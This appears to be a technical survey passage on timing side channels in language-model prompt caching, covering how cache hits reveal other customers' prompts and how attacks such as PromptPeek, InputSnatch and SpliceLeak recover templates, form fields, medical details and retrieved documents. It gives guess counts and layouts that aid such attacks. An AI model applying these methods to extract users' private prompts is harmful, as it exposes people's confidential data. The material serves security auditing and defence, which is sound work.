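| 3B, Apple M4 | 781 | 1,861 | 173 | 1,688 |
| 7.6B, A100 | 1,447 | 104.1 | 38.7 | 65 |
| 7.6B, A100 | 2,119 | 149.6 | 32.8 | 117 |
| 7.6B, H100 | 2,048 | 92.1 | 37.2 | 55 |
| 7.6B, H100 | 8,192 | 345.1 | 53.0 | 292 |
| 32B, H100 | 8,192 | 1,421 | 91 | 1,330 |

The gap in milliseconds between hit and miss times is more informative here than their ratio. Under Addagada's limit, a ratio below 0.40 is a breach, and the shorter opening on the A100 was only just under it, at 0.37. With an opening of about 1,200 tokens, the ratio would probably have passed 0.40, and the server would have counted as safe despite a gap of about 50 milliseconds.

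### Where the simple estimate fails

The formula treats every token as equally expensive, but in most models each token also attends to all the tokens before it. For each pair of tokens, this attention step takes about four operations per layer for every unit of the model's width (the number of values that represent a token inside the model). With L layers of width W, the computation that a hit skips becomes

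2 × P × n + 2 × L × W × n².

In Song and colleagues' example, a seven-billion-parameter model, L is 32 and W is 4,096. Attention adds 4% at 2,000 tokens and 56% at 30,000, and beyond about 53,000 tokens it requires more computation than everything else combined. This growth is already visible in the H100 measurements, where the time per token of an uncached prompt rose by about 10% between the shorter and the longer prompts, close to the 11% that the formula gives for the example model.

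The next table shows the results of both versions of the formula for a single GPU running at the A100's effective speed of 215 trillion operations per second. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model are based on 80 layers with a width of 8,192.

| Cached tokens | 7B, linear | 7B, with attention | 70B, linear | 70B, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 1.3 s | 1.3 s |
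| 30,000 | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| 120,000 | 7.8 s | 25 s | 78 s | 166 s |

Providers run large models on several GPUs at once, since customers would otherwise wait for minutes. At 16-bit precision, a model of 70 billion parameters does not fit on one A100 anyway. Eight GPUs would cut these times to an eighth at best, and communication between the GPUs reduces that gain. For mixture-of-experts models, P should count only the parameters that process a given token, which may be a small fraction of the total. Some recent models also restrict attention in many of their layers to nearby tokens, which reduces the quadratic term. Even with these reductions, a cache hit on a context of tens of thousands of tokens can easily save a second or more on a large model.

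Loading time matters more if the server moves cached data out of GPU memory. In Song and colleagues' example model, each token's keys and values occupy about half a megabyte. Loading one token takes 21 microseconds at 25 gigabytes per second, a plausible rate between a host's main memory and its GPU. Recomputing it at the A100's effective speed takes 65 microseconds, so a cache hit would keep about two thirds of its advantage. Loading from a disk at five gigabytes per second would take 105 microseconds, longer than recomputing. Newer models tend to store less data per token. The 32-billion-parameter model in the H100 study needs only about a quarter of a megabyte, although recomputing each token requires far more computation.

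This may partly explain why Gu and colleagues found no timing difference on DeepSeek's service, even though its token counts confirmed cache hits. DeepSeek had announced that its feature caches on disk. However, Gu and colleagues did not test that explanation, and network noise or a fast model could have had the same effect.

Hybrid models need a different calculation. In some layers, they replace the growing list of keys and values with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of the text so far. *PrefixChain* (2026) explains that the model overwrites this state with each new token, so a server can't recover an earlier point by shortening the cache. It can only resume from a point where it saved a copy. If two prompts share 10,000 tokens but the last usable copy was saved at token 8,000, the timing gap reflects only those 8,000 tokens.

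### What the sweeps found

Pennas and colleagues varied length, model and GPU in one series of experiments on vLLM. The models ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most ran on a single A100, one of the seven-billion-parameter models also ran on an H100, and the largest was split across two H100s. To compare lengths and models, the researchers sent one request per second and plotted the response times of hits and misses.

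For every model except the smallest, the gap between hits and misses became noticeable beyond a certain prefix length and then kept growing. Larger models reached that point with shorter prefixes. This is expected if every hit takes at least a minimum time F, since a larger model needs fewer tokens to exceed F. At 0.5 billion parameters, hits and misses were practically indistinguishable because, by the estimate, such a model takes only about two milliseconds to compute 500 tokens at the A100's effective speed.

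Moving the 7-billion-parameter model from the A100 to the H100 made misses much faster, which narrowed the gap between hits and misses. On short prompts, the two timing distributions overlapped noticeably more on the H100. The sweep does not isolate the effect of size at the top of the range, because the 70-billion-parameter model also ran on more GPUs, of a different type. If anything, this strengthens the result, since hits and misses separated clearly despite the faster hardware.

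Gu and colleagues varied length and model size on commercial services in 2024, with less clear results. On three services running 8-billion-parameter Llama models, their average precision was fairly high and stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens, but fell to chance as prompts became shorter. It also fell to chance when they kept the prompt at 1,000 tokens and shortened only the part that matched the cache, so total prompt length cannot be used in place of matched length.

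They detected caching on all the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models that Fireworks offered, but found no clear relationship between model size and precision. This may still be consistent with the results of Pennas and colleagues, who mostly kept the hardware fixed. A commercial provider will usually run a larger model on more or faster GPUs to keep response times acceptable, so P and S rise together. Misses caused by routing could also have hidden a trend. An outsider testing a commercial service should therefore not assume that its largest model leaks the most.

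*Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) compared vLLM and SGLang with prefix caching switched on and off. Caching sped up reasoning models with at least 14 billion parameters but increased latency on models with 7 billion. These results cover whole workloads, so individual hits may still have been faster than misses on the smaller models. They suggest, however, that the overhead of caching on a small model can cancel much of the time a hit saves.

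A short prefix can still leak information through timing. Song and colleagues timed 15-token prompts on SGLang over a local network, with and without a cache match on the last token. The two timing distributions were visibly separate for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On system prompts of various lengths, a single comparison with the larger model identified 88% of one-token hits, with a false positive rate of 10%. In such a short pass, the GPU spends most of its time reading weights, so one token more or less should hardly change the timing. The difference probably has some other cause in the engine, which a tester could discover only by measuring.

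### Agents and coding assistants

Agents are among the applications most exposed to timing side channels. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task, using tools such as web search or a command line between calls. Every call repeats the fixed instructions, the tool definitions and everything that has happened so far, including any files a coding assistant has read.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. In the median call, the provider read about 119,000 tokens from its cache and processed 875 new ones. The cache supplied 95.7% of all prompt tokens. Most security experiments use far shorter contexts. Abu Bakar's main server, for example, ran an eight-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,096 tokens per request.

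Most of those 119,000 tokens are the developer's own history, which no other customer is likely to have sent, so reusing them saves time but reveals nothing across accounts. Addagada points out that different users mainly share the application's instructions and tool definitions and, for a code assistant, the repository. An application's instructions may be a trade secret, and a repository often is. Addagada considers agents and code assistants more serious cases because their shared openings are long and sensitive. The length makes a cache hit easy to recognise, although an attacker still has to reproduce the text exactly from its first token.

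The saving that customers see on commercial services varies by model. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt on four models, with 40 sessions per condition. They disabled caching for the baseline by putting a unique identifier at the start of each prompt. With the best of three caching strategies for each model, average TTFT fell by 30.9% on GPT-4o, 22.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.0% on GPT-5.2 and 6.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The abstract's range of 13 to 31% leaves out Gemini.) On GPT-4o, caching the entire conversation made responses 8.8% slower, perhaps because the service spent time storing tool results that no later request reused.

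These percentages are smaller than those from the laboratory, where caching reduced TTFT by a factor of six at 8,192 tokens. A commercial TTFT also includes the network, the queue and the processing of new text. In a separate test of prompt length, however, caching cut GPT-4o's median TTFT by 60% at 50,000 tokens, from 4,290 to 1,699 milliseconds. A difference of 2.6 seconds would be noticeable on almost any connection.

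The shortest prompts in that test had 500 tokens, too few for these services to cache. OpenAI and Anthropic required at least 1,024 tokens for the models in the study, and Google required 4,096. Yet on three of the models, the condition meant to use the cache was 10 to 18% slower. Caching could not have caused this difference, so it measures the noise, and it is about as large as the gain on GPT-5.2 in the main experiment.

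All four models have since been superseded. The more recent logs from Zhu and colleagues have no uncached baseline, so they can't provide a new figure for the gain, but they show that hits also slow down as contexts grow. Codex's estimated median TTFT rose from about 1.5 seconds at 12,000 tokens to 2.9 seconds at 185,000, although most of each prompt came from the cache. Shewale and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale, with hits rising from 37 milliseconds at 2,048 shared tokens to 53 at 8,192. F is therefore not quite constant, and treating it as constant will somewhat overstate the gap for very long contexts.

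Large models and long contexts also fill the cache faster, which works against the attacker. On the 94-gigabyte H100, the cache had room for at least 1.25 million tokens with the 7.6-billion-parameter model loaded, but only 79,280 with the 32-billion-parameter model, which is less than one median coding-agent context. When Shewale and colleagues cycled through 128 prompt openings of 8,192 tokens each on the larger model, the hit rate fell to 5.6%. Large models and long contexts make a hit easier to detect, but they can also push the cached data out before the attacker's probe arrives, unless the operator adds GPUs or keeps cached data elsewhere.

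### How a test misses the leak

Suppose a tester sends 300-token prompts to a 0.5-billion-parameter model on an H100 and finds no leak. At roughly 400 trillion operations per second, the speed the H100 measurements imply, a cache hit avoids at most 0.75 milliseconds of computation, and the minimum duration of a forward pass probably masks even that. The model's operator may also serve a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s to customers whose prompts share openings of 30,000 tokens. A hit on that model avoids about 1.7 seconds of computation under ideal scaling.

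An audit can also miss a leak under less extreme choices. For example, the network and other requests might add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds to timings from the 7.6-billion-parameter model on the H100. At 2,048 shared tokens, the 55-millisecond gap would then give a d of 0.55 and a best one-shot advantage of 0.22. An audit with 250 samples per procedure and the strict significance level of Gu and colleagues, which requires a difference of about 0.27, would usually miss the leak. At 8,192 tokens, d would be 2.9 and the advantage 0.86. The same audit of the same server would almost certainly detect the leak, and a single guess would be right 93% of the time.

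A test should cover a range of matched lengths, up to the longest prompt opening that different customers could plausibly share. For a chat service, this might mean 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. A service for agents also needs tests at 30,000 tokens and at 100,000 or more. Lengths below the provider's minimum for caching are useful as a control, but a negative result there does not rule out a timing difference for longer prompts.

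The test should use the same model and hardware as the production service, including the number of GPUs and where cached data is stored. If an operator offers several models, the largest is the natural starting point, but a medium-sized model on older GPUs may have a wider timing gap. The engine's token budget per step should also match, because Sun and Xiao found that it affects how short a text an attacker can detect through the queue.

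Average prompt length is a poor basis for deciding what to test because it can hide a few very long prompts. If a customer sends one 30,000-token document and a hundred 200-token chat messages, the average is about 500 tokens. At that length, a seven-billion-parameter model on a fast GPU may show hardly any timing gap, but a cache hit on the document would save more than a second. CacheSolidarity, a defence by Pennas and colleagues, uses the average length of recent prompts, along with the request rate, to decide when to turn isolation on or off.

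## Predictable prompts and repeated templates

The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on how much of the prompt they already know and how many values the rest could plausibly take. The number of cached tokens, the model and the GPU determine only how clearly the attacker can check each guess. The same server can therefore be safe for one kind of prompt and unsafe for another.

### Goals and their costs

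Addagada separates attacks by what the attacker wants to learn. The most ambitious goal is to reconstruct text the attacker knows nothing about. On a cache with 16-token blocks, the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens gives 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possible blocks, which is too many to search.

Suppose the victim uses a banking application that turns a form into the request "Show transactions for account" followed by an eight-digit number and a month. The attacker uses the same application and so knows the wording. If the attacker also knows the month, only 10⁸ possibilities remain, or between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if the leading digits identify a branch. Checking whether one particular account number is in the cache takes a single request.

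| Goal | Already known | Guesses needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct free text, 16-token blocks | Nothing | Vocabulary¹⁶ per block | 10⁸³ |
| Reconstruct free text, single-token matching | Nothing | Vocabulary per token | Up to 2.4 million for 16 tokens |
| Fill in a field | The template | Plausible values of the field | 10⁸ |
| Choose among candidates | A short list of texts | At most the length of the list | 4 for four documents |
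| Confirm one value | The template and the value | One | 1 |

Addagada's general formula for the number of guesses needed to reconstruct an unknown text is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. This overstates the number for long texts, because an attacker who has found one block can move on to the next. The formula also does not apply to a cache that matches single tokens, where the number of guesses grows in proportion to length.

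A language model can reduce these numbers, but not always enough to make guessing practical. If it narrowed every token to ten equally likely candidates, a 16-token block would still have 10¹⁶ possible combinations. With two candidates per token, it would have 65,536, few enough for an attacker to try. Stock phrases and legal boilerplate may therefore be exposed even on a cache with 16-token blocks.

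Time also limits the search. Zheng and colleagues took a limit of 5,000 requests a minute from one of OpenAI's account tiers. At that rate, trying 10⁴ account numbers takes two minutes, 10⁶ takes more than three hours and 10⁸ takes about two weeks, but providers keep cached text for only about five minutes to 24 hours. The guesses also fill the cache. If each one adds a single block, a million guesses add 16 million tokens, which would push the victim's block out of the cache on most GPUs long before the search ended. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a search through 10,000 numbers would turn up about ten wrong numbers along with the right one.

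Choosing among a few candidates is much easier, and Sun and Xiao prove a limit on how well it can go. Suppose that the candidates have equal length and differ in one stretch of text aligned to block boundaries, and that no attacker can reach a one-shot advantage above ε on that stretch. The attacker then picks the right candidate with probability at most

m + (1 − m) × 2ε,

where m is the probability of the likeliest candidate before any probing. For four equally likely documents and ε = 0.1, the limit is 40%, against 25% for blind guessing.

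Success rates from different papers are hard to compare for this reason. A 60% success rate at recovering unknown text is a far stronger result than 60% at picking one of four documents. Addagada's attack success rates do not help, because they come from a simulation built so that attacks on the undefended system always succeed.

### Why larger blocks do not protect forms

Matching 16-token blocks instead of single tokens raises the number of guesses needed to reconstruct free text from millions to 10⁸³. It doesn't make the account number harder to guess, because the attacker already knows the words around it. Each guess therefore supplies a complete block, and the number of plausible account numbers is the same for any block size. Addagada concludes that larger blocks fail in the deployments where the data is most sensitive.

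That is mostly right, but it assumes that the attacker knows everything else in the block. A block that contains the end of an account number may also contain the text after it. If that text is a month, the attacker has to try up to 12 versions of every number. If it is the customer's own question, a single request no longer confirms anything, because the attacker also has to guess the start of the question. The example request may also be too short to fill a 16-token block, and vLLM would then cache nothing unless other text, such as the application's instructions, came before it.

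The same reasoning applies to forms with several fields. Suppose a form asks for one of 100 ages, one of two sexes and one of 1,000 illnesses. If all three answers fall in one block, the attacker faces 200,000 combinations. If each answer falls in its own block, the attacker can guess the age, then the sex, then the illness, in at most 1,102 tries. Long stretches of fixed wording between the fields make this separation more likely.

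### Where the unknown text stands

Matching starts at the first token and stops at the first difference, so a difference prevents reuse if it comes early but barely reduces it if it comes late. Addagada therefore treats prompt layout as a security control. A service that begins every prompt with a customer or request identifier already has near-total isolation, but gives up all reuse between customers. Services are most exposed when their prompts begin with a long shared text.

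However, a long shared text before a field does little to help an attacker check that field. Suppose 2,000 tokens of instructions precede an account number. Every user of the application sends those instructions, so they are in the cache whether or not the attacker's guess is right. A correct guess adds perhaps one block to the match. On the A100 server, where an uncached token takes about 0.07 milliseconds, one block saves about 1.1 milliseconds, compared with 117 milliseconds for a hit on the entire opening. Even 1.1 milliseconds is optimistic, because a forward pass takes a minimum time however short it is.

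Sun and Xiao found that on an idle vLLM server, a hit on 16 tokens gave an advantage of only 0.07 from the probe's own response time with one eight-billion-parameter model and 0.16 with another. A guess would therefore be right 54% to 58% of the time. (Requests queued behind the probe reveal far more.) A test that measures the timing gap on a whole 2,000-token opening would badly overstate how well an attacker can check a field at the end of it.

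The reverse layout is more dangerous. If the field comes first and a long text known to the attacker follows, the long text matches the cache only if the attacker's guess is right. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, tested such a prompt, which consisted of the words "Patient medical profile", then an illness, then a shared document of about 2,000 tokens. The attacker had five common illnesses to choose from. In their detailed example, requests with a wrong illness took 1,155 milliseconds on average, and those with the right one took 98. Over 30 tasks of this type, the median gap was smaller, at 358 milliseconds on one model and 446 on another, but the attacker identified the right value in all 30 tasks on both models, with about 21 requests per task. The paper is about a different kind of cache, but it attributes the gap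 in the detailed example to the loss of an ordinary prefix match.

An early difference protects a prompt only if the attacker cannot guess it. A random identifier at the start of a prompt protects it, but a patient's name there only prevents accidental reuse between patients. Anyone who tries the right name gets a large, easily visible time saving. Addagada's advice to look at whatever varies earliest needs this qualification, at least where the text after the varying part is public or common to all customers.

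Addagada considers free-text chat comparatively safe, because two customers rarely type the same text, and sees prompts filled in from forms as the dangerous case. Batch jobs that classify thousands of records with one fixed template have the same structure as form-filled prompts, as do extraction jobs that put the same worked examples before every record.

### PromptPeek: one token at a time

PromptPeek, the attack that relies on the order of responses on SGLang, shows how much predictability helps an attacker when a cache matches single tokens. Wu and colleagues ran it against a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100, using a copy of the same model on the attacker's side to propose likely next tokens. They tested it with no prior knowledge, with only the template known, and with only the user's input known.

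The prompts came from three public collections: 180 fill-in templates from a prompt marketplace, 153 descriptions of a role for the model to play, and 1,000 short instructions. The guess counts in the table are averages per recovered text.

| Prompts | Fully recovered, nothing known | Guesses | Fully recovered, template known | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in templates (180) | 56 | 4,843 | 170 | 3,115 |
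| Roles (153) | 120 | 1,502 | 151 | 1,234 |
| Instructions (1,000) | 899 | 2,183 | 997 | 948 |

Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95% with no prior knowledge and 99% when the attacker knew the template, but these count partial recoveries as successes. The attack recovered 31% of the fill-in prompts in full without prior knowledge and 94% with the template. Partial recovery can still be harmful. From one long budgeting prompt, the attacker recovered only the first fields, but those contained the victim's monthly income and regular expenses.

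More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses once the attacker knew either the template or the input. A small number of hard tokens accounted for most of the guesses. In a question about the division of the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In another prompt, 1,200 guesses were not enough to find the first token of a Turkish sentence. The attack works from left to right, so the reconstruction ends at the first token the attacker cannot find, even if the later tokens would have been easy to guess.

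The paper's best-known example is a template for calculating body mass index, from which the attacker recovered the victim's sex, age, weight and height with 60 guesses. That is about a fiftieth of the average for fill-in templates, but it excludes the dummy requests sent before and after the guesses. The attack needs more dummies on each side than the server's maximum batch size, which was 16 here. Wu and colleagues sent guesses one at a time in the cost experiments, and at that rate 60 guesses would require over 1,900 dummies. An attacker could reduce that by sending guesses in groups, but the total would probably still be well above 60.

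It is unclear how far these results apply to other prompts. The attacker used the same model as the server, and the guessing model may have been trained on public prompt collections, which would make those prompts easier to guess than a company's unpublished ones. The marketplace prompts, with their typos, emojis and odd formatting, were much harder to recover than the others. The token-by-token procedure would not work on a cache with 16-token blocks.

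### InputSnatch: one field at a time

Zheng and colleagues designed InputSnatch for block-based caches. They targeted a medical consultation form modelled on an existing service, with fields for age, sex, disease history, symptoms, duration and the type of advice wanted. They filled it with 16,276 cases they extracted from real conversations between patients and doctors, and estimated the search space at more than 2 × 10⁴² combinations.

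The attacker recovers one field at a time instead of searching those combinations. Once a field is known, the attacker keeps it fixed and tries values for the next one, with random text in the fields after it. Earlier answers narrow the next search, since age and sex make some diseases more likely than others. The attack assumes that neighbouring fields start at least a block apart. The form's padding made this easier: placeholder text extended the disease and symptom fields to 100 characters, so known filler completed the blocks that the victim's words had started.

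Checking the guesses was comparatively easy. The server ran a 70-billion-parameter model under vLLM on eight A40 GPUs. After 600 calibration requests with 800-token prompts, a classifier using response time correctly identified the exact number of block hits 86% of the time and which fields had hit 97% of the time. With a model this large on a local server, even a single block hit was often detectable.

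Finding the right guesses was harder. Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of proposing values, first without limits and then with limits of five minutes per attack, 5,000 requests per minute and 250,000 cached tokens. Without limits, the method that combined likely words recovered the disease field in 67.5% of cases and the entire form in 49%, but it needed about 500,000 attempts on average. Under the limits, it still recovered the disease field in 62% of cases, but the entire form in only 9.5%. A simple statistical model that used the links between fields did best on entire forms under the limits, recovering 12.5% with an average of 1,086 attempts. It recovered the symptoms in 13.5% of cases. A fine-tuned language model recovered nothing within the five-minute limit.

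The often-quoted 62% is therefore the rate for a single field, and it may be slightly too high. The average time listed for that method is 348, apparently in seconds, which exceeds the five-minute limit. Half of the test cases came from the same data as the training cases, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. A hospital whose patients describe their illnesses in unusual words would be harder to attack. The paper's other main figure, success rates of 43% to 100% on legal questions, comes from semantic caches and is not evidence about prefix caches.

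### How much personal data prompts contain

The harm from a correct guess depends on what people put into their prompts. Pennas and colleagues used an automatic detector to find personal information in four public datasets. They then hid the detected items and tested whether BERT, a small language model that fills gaps in text, could restore them.

| Dataset | Prompts | With personal data | Hidden items recovered |
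|---|---|---|---|
| Flan (training tasks) | 553,869 | 76.1% | 40.4% |
| UltraChat (chats) | 10,000 | 27.2% | 52.5% |
| ShareGPT (chats) | 702,151 | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| OASST1 (assistant logs) | 39,283 | 19.0% | 30.8% |

The highest values in this table are weak evidence about customers' secrets. Flan, a collection of tasks for training models, has the highest share of prompts with personal data. Pennas and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. The detector counts such names and places as personal information although they are public. UltraChat has the highest recovery rate, but two chatbots wrote it, according to Wu and colleagues. The datasets with human users, ShareGPT and OASST1, have personal data in about a fifth to a quarter of prompts and recovery rates of 23% and 31%.

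The recovery test does not involve a cache either. It shows that a language model can often guess a missing name from its surroundings, which suggests that attackers would need fewer guesses than the size of the vocabulary implies. But BERT reads the text on both sides of the gap, while an attacker who works through a free-text prompt from left to right knows only what comes before it. The test is closer to an attack on a template, where the attacker knows the surrounding words. It still does not show whether two customers would share a cached opening up to the gap, or whether the timing would confirm a correct guess.

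Counting sensitive tokens instead of prompts gives a much smaller number. In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed prompts built from MSMARCO, a collection of search questions with retrieved passages. The user's own text made up 8.8% of the prompt, and a detector marked 2.3% of that text as sensitive, or 0.2% of all tokens. This is compatible with the result from Pennas and colleagues, who count a prompt if it contains even one personal item. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 0.2% is two tokens, which is enough for a name.

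*CACHEPRUNE* uses the low share to argue that most cached text is safe to share. But the same figure means that over 90% of the prompt consists of instructions and passages that an attacker may be able to obtain elsewhere, with a few unknown words among them. A detector of personal information would also miss other kinds of secrets. For example, a list of retrieved documents may contain no names and still show what a company is working on.

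### Retrieved documents

Many applications search a document collection for each question and put the best passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker with access to the same collection can use its passages as candidates instead of inventing their own.

Sun and Xiao tested this with the default pipeline of LlamaIndex, a widely used RAG library, over 48 Wikipedia articles divided into 429 passages. A victim asked a question, and the attacker had to identify which of four passages the pipeline had retrieved first. The attacker read the cache through requests queued around the probe and chose correctly in 97% of cases on an idle server, 95% at a quarter of its capacity and 85% at half, compared with 25% by chance.

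The set-up helped the attacker in two ways. In this experiment alone, the attacker knew when the victim asked, which rules out many earlier causes of a cache hit. The attacker also had only four candidates to test, which keeps false alarms rare. If the false alarm rate of 1.9% to 2.8% applied to each wrong passage in a search of all 429, about 8 to 12 would look cached along with the right one. A real attacker would probably need some idea of the topic first. But a shortlist of four is quite plausible for a collection such as a law firm's case files, and the attacker would learn which case somebody is asking about.

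On an ordinary prefix cache, this works only if everything before the passage is the same for both customers. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model. A correct guess of a 300-token document saved 17.68 milliseconds when the attacker also had the right opening. With the wrong opening, the difference was 0.06 milliseconds, far below the noise. A private instruction or customer profile at the start of the prompt therefore hides the retrieved documents that follow, as long as the attacker cannot guess that opening text.

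Some newer systems remove this protection to reuse more. LMCache, an add-on for vLLM, can reuse a passage's stored keys and values even when different text precedes it. These are not quite right in the new position because they depend on the earlier text. *CACHEPRUNE* describes a method called CacheBlend, which compares stored and fresh values in the model's first layer and recomputes the 15% of tokens that deviate most. This is much faster than a full computation but slightly less accurate.

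Sun and colleagues attacked this kind of reuse in June 2026 with a method called SpliceLeak. With contexts of 16,000 tokens, requests that reused a cached document took 7,656 milliseconds on average, and those that did not took 8,120. If there were 30 measurements in each group, the p-value of 0.025 implies that this 464-millisecond difference is only about 0.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d). A single reading would then correctly identify whether a request reused the document about 62% of the time.

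SpliceLeak also targets the private text in front of a shared document. The attacker first estimates the length of that text from the response time, then guesses its tokens from right to left. The attack recovered every token in 65 tasks with ten unknown tokens each, with a median gap of about 104 milliseconds between right and wrong guesses. However, the true token was always among the 21 candidates, so these tests measure only how well the attacker can check a guess, not how often a language model would propose the right one.

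Other parts of the attack are also unclear. The second stage needs the exact length of the private text, but the paper gives the first stage's precision as a single token in one place and 30 tokens either way in another. The paper also credits reduced recomputation for the faster response to a correct guess, but if CacheBlend always recomputes 15% of the tokens, a correct guess should not reduce the work. The paper's simpler and stronger finding is that reuse outside the prefix can reveal a retrieved document even when the attacker doesn't know how the victim's prompt begins.

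A standard precaution is to start every prompt with unique text, which guarantees a miss on a prefix cache. If the cache can match passages anywhere in a prompt, the text after the unique opening can still hit, so a tester has to make the whole prompt new.

### Random text and realistic templates

Random text is still best for measuring the timing gap, because with realistic text it is much harder to be sure that a supposed miss is really a miss. But nobody would guess 1,000 random tokens, so a test that uses only random text cannot show whether an attacker could learn an account number or a diagnosis.

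A template test can keep most of the statistical advantages if only the field is random. The tester sends the template once to cache it, and the victim then sends it with one of two invented account numbers of equal length, chosen at random. The tester then probes for one of the two numbers. Because the template is cached in both cases, the test measures the difference an attacker would have to rely on. Addagada's rule that less than 5% of the tokens in the cold arm may hit the cache would reject this test, because the template is meant to be cached. The check has to cover the block that contains the field instead.

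The test also needs a realistic list of wrong answers. For a bank, this might be the 10,000 numbers of one branch, and for a clinic it might be the illnesses it treats, in the words its staff use. The tester can then record how many guesses the attacker needed before the victim's text left the cache and how many wrong values looked cached. If the application lets customers reorder the fields or add their own instructions, the tester should repeat the measurement with the sensitive field near the start and near the end. The field's position can change the timing gap from about 1 millisecond to more than 100.

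## Quiet periods and busy periods

A 100-millisecond gap between cache hits and misses is easy to see on an idle server but hard to see on a busy one, where other customers' requests delay each response by a different, unpredictable amount. Load changes over the day and from one second to the next, so the same probe can be reliable at night and nearly useless at noon. Load also fills the cache, so a busy server may discard the victim's text before the attacker probes for it. Noisy timing and discarded text look the same in a test report, but they protect the victim under different conditions.

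### Blurred response times

Variation in delay hinders the attacker, because d is roughly the time a hit saves divided by the standard deviation of the response times. A delay that is the same for every request does not, because it slows hits and misses equally. Suppose a hit saves 100 milliseconds and the noise is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, d is 4 and a single guess is right 98% of the time. If the standard deviation rises to 100 milliseconds, d falls to 1 and accuracy falls to 69%. At a standard deviation of 400 milliseconds, accuracy is 55%.

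Other customers' requests make a probe's queueing and execution times vary more, and they can also reduce the time a cache hit saves. When prompts are waiting, vLLM fills each step up to its token budget. If the probe's text is cached, other prompts may use the freed space, and the step then takes about as long as it would after a miss. This probably explains a result of Sun and Xiao, who replayed recorded traffic on an L40S GPU. On the idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds. At a quarter and half of the server's capacity, the median response times of hits and misses differed by only 1 to 16 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds. The advantage from the probe's own response time was between −0.03 and 0.19.

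Noise alone would not have reduced the advantage that far. With the full saving of 68 milliseconds, the same standard deviations would have allowed an advantage of 0.29 to 0.57. But in this test the attacker sent 16 short requests after the probe, and these could use the freed room, so a probe sent alone might have kept more of its saving.

Longer texts are harder to hide because a miss on 4,096 tokens needs about two more full steps than a hit, and a full step on this server lasts about 156 milliseconds. Filling those steps with other prompts does not remove them. For texts of this length, Sun and Xiao still measured an advantage of 0.79 to 0.97 from the probe's response time alone.

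### The load sweep

Pennas and colleagues raised the request rate in steps on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and plotted the response times. The times for hits and misses were clearly separate at low rates and merged as the rate rose. The researchers then computed how much the two distributions overlapped for models of different sizes. At high rates, the overlap was nearly complete for every model, on both the A100 and the H100. The researchers attribute this to batching and to head-of-line blocking, in which a long request delays those behind it, and conclude that high load effectively eliminates the leak.

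That conclusion is too broad because the plotted prompts shared at most 500 tokens, which a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 computes in roughly 60 milliseconds. The sweep shows that load hides a saving of that size from someone who times single responses. It is weak evidence that load would also hide the larger saving from a shared document of several thousand tokens.

Eviction could have produced the same result, since a request expected to hit the cache is as slow as a miss once the text has left it. But another experiment by Pennas and colleagues suggests that eviction wasn't the main cause. With the same model and ordinary prefix caching, the average response time increased as the request rate rose, while the hit rate stayed constant.

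The overlap also varied within a single ten-minute run on one server, rising and falling with the request rate and the length of the prompts. Even with no protection switched on, some of the simulated attacks in that run failed because they came when hits and misses overlapped heavily.

### Seven studies on a live server

Pennas and colleagues generated all the traffic on their server. Abu Bakar used a server that real users were working on at the time, and added artificial load on top of their traffic. This server ran an eight-billion-parameter model under vLLM on an Nvidia GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark desktop machine. Background workers, scripts that send one request after another, supplied the extra load. Each trial timed a text once uncached and once cached.

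| Study | What varied | Mean d without workers | Mean d with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or four workers | 1.13 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Zero, two, four or eight workers | 0.78 | 0.21, 0.14, 0.08 |
| 3 | Number of workers and length of their answers | Not tested | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| 4 | As in 3, with overlap measured | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 5 | Share of the probe's duration overlapped by workers' requests | 0.30 | 0.02 at 39%, 0.14 at full overlap |
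| 6 | Three conditions of 5, interleaved | 0.25 | 0.03 and 0.07 |
| 7 | vLLM on two GPUs, zero or four workers | 3.42 | 0.51 |
| 7 | SGLang on one GPU, zero or four workers | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 7 | SGLang on two GPUs, zero or four workers | 0.36 | 0.47 |

In Study 2, two workers cut d from 0.78 to 0.21, and increasing the number to four and then eight made no statistically detectable difference. Abu Bakar concludes that the signal collapses when sustained load begins, rather than fading gradually as workers are added. The initial drop is well supported (t = 8.4), but the lack of change after that is less certain because each level had only 12 runs. The published means and standard deviations give a drop of 0.13 between two workers and eight, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with a further decline to almost nothing.

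d can also vary widely between runs even when its average is low. In Study 3, with one worker requesting 16-token answers, d averaged 0.06 but had a standard deviation of 0.71 between runs. In Study 4, with the same kind of worker, d ranged from −0.91 to 0.79, although the worker's requests overlapped the probes more than 96% of the time. With two workers requesting four-token answers, d stayed between 0.12 and 0.18. Abu Bakar suspects that the single worker alternates between busy and idle at about the same pace as the probes, so one probe of a pair may reach a free server and the other a busy one. This would help the attacker in some runs and reverse the answer in others, and the attacker usually couldn't tell which.

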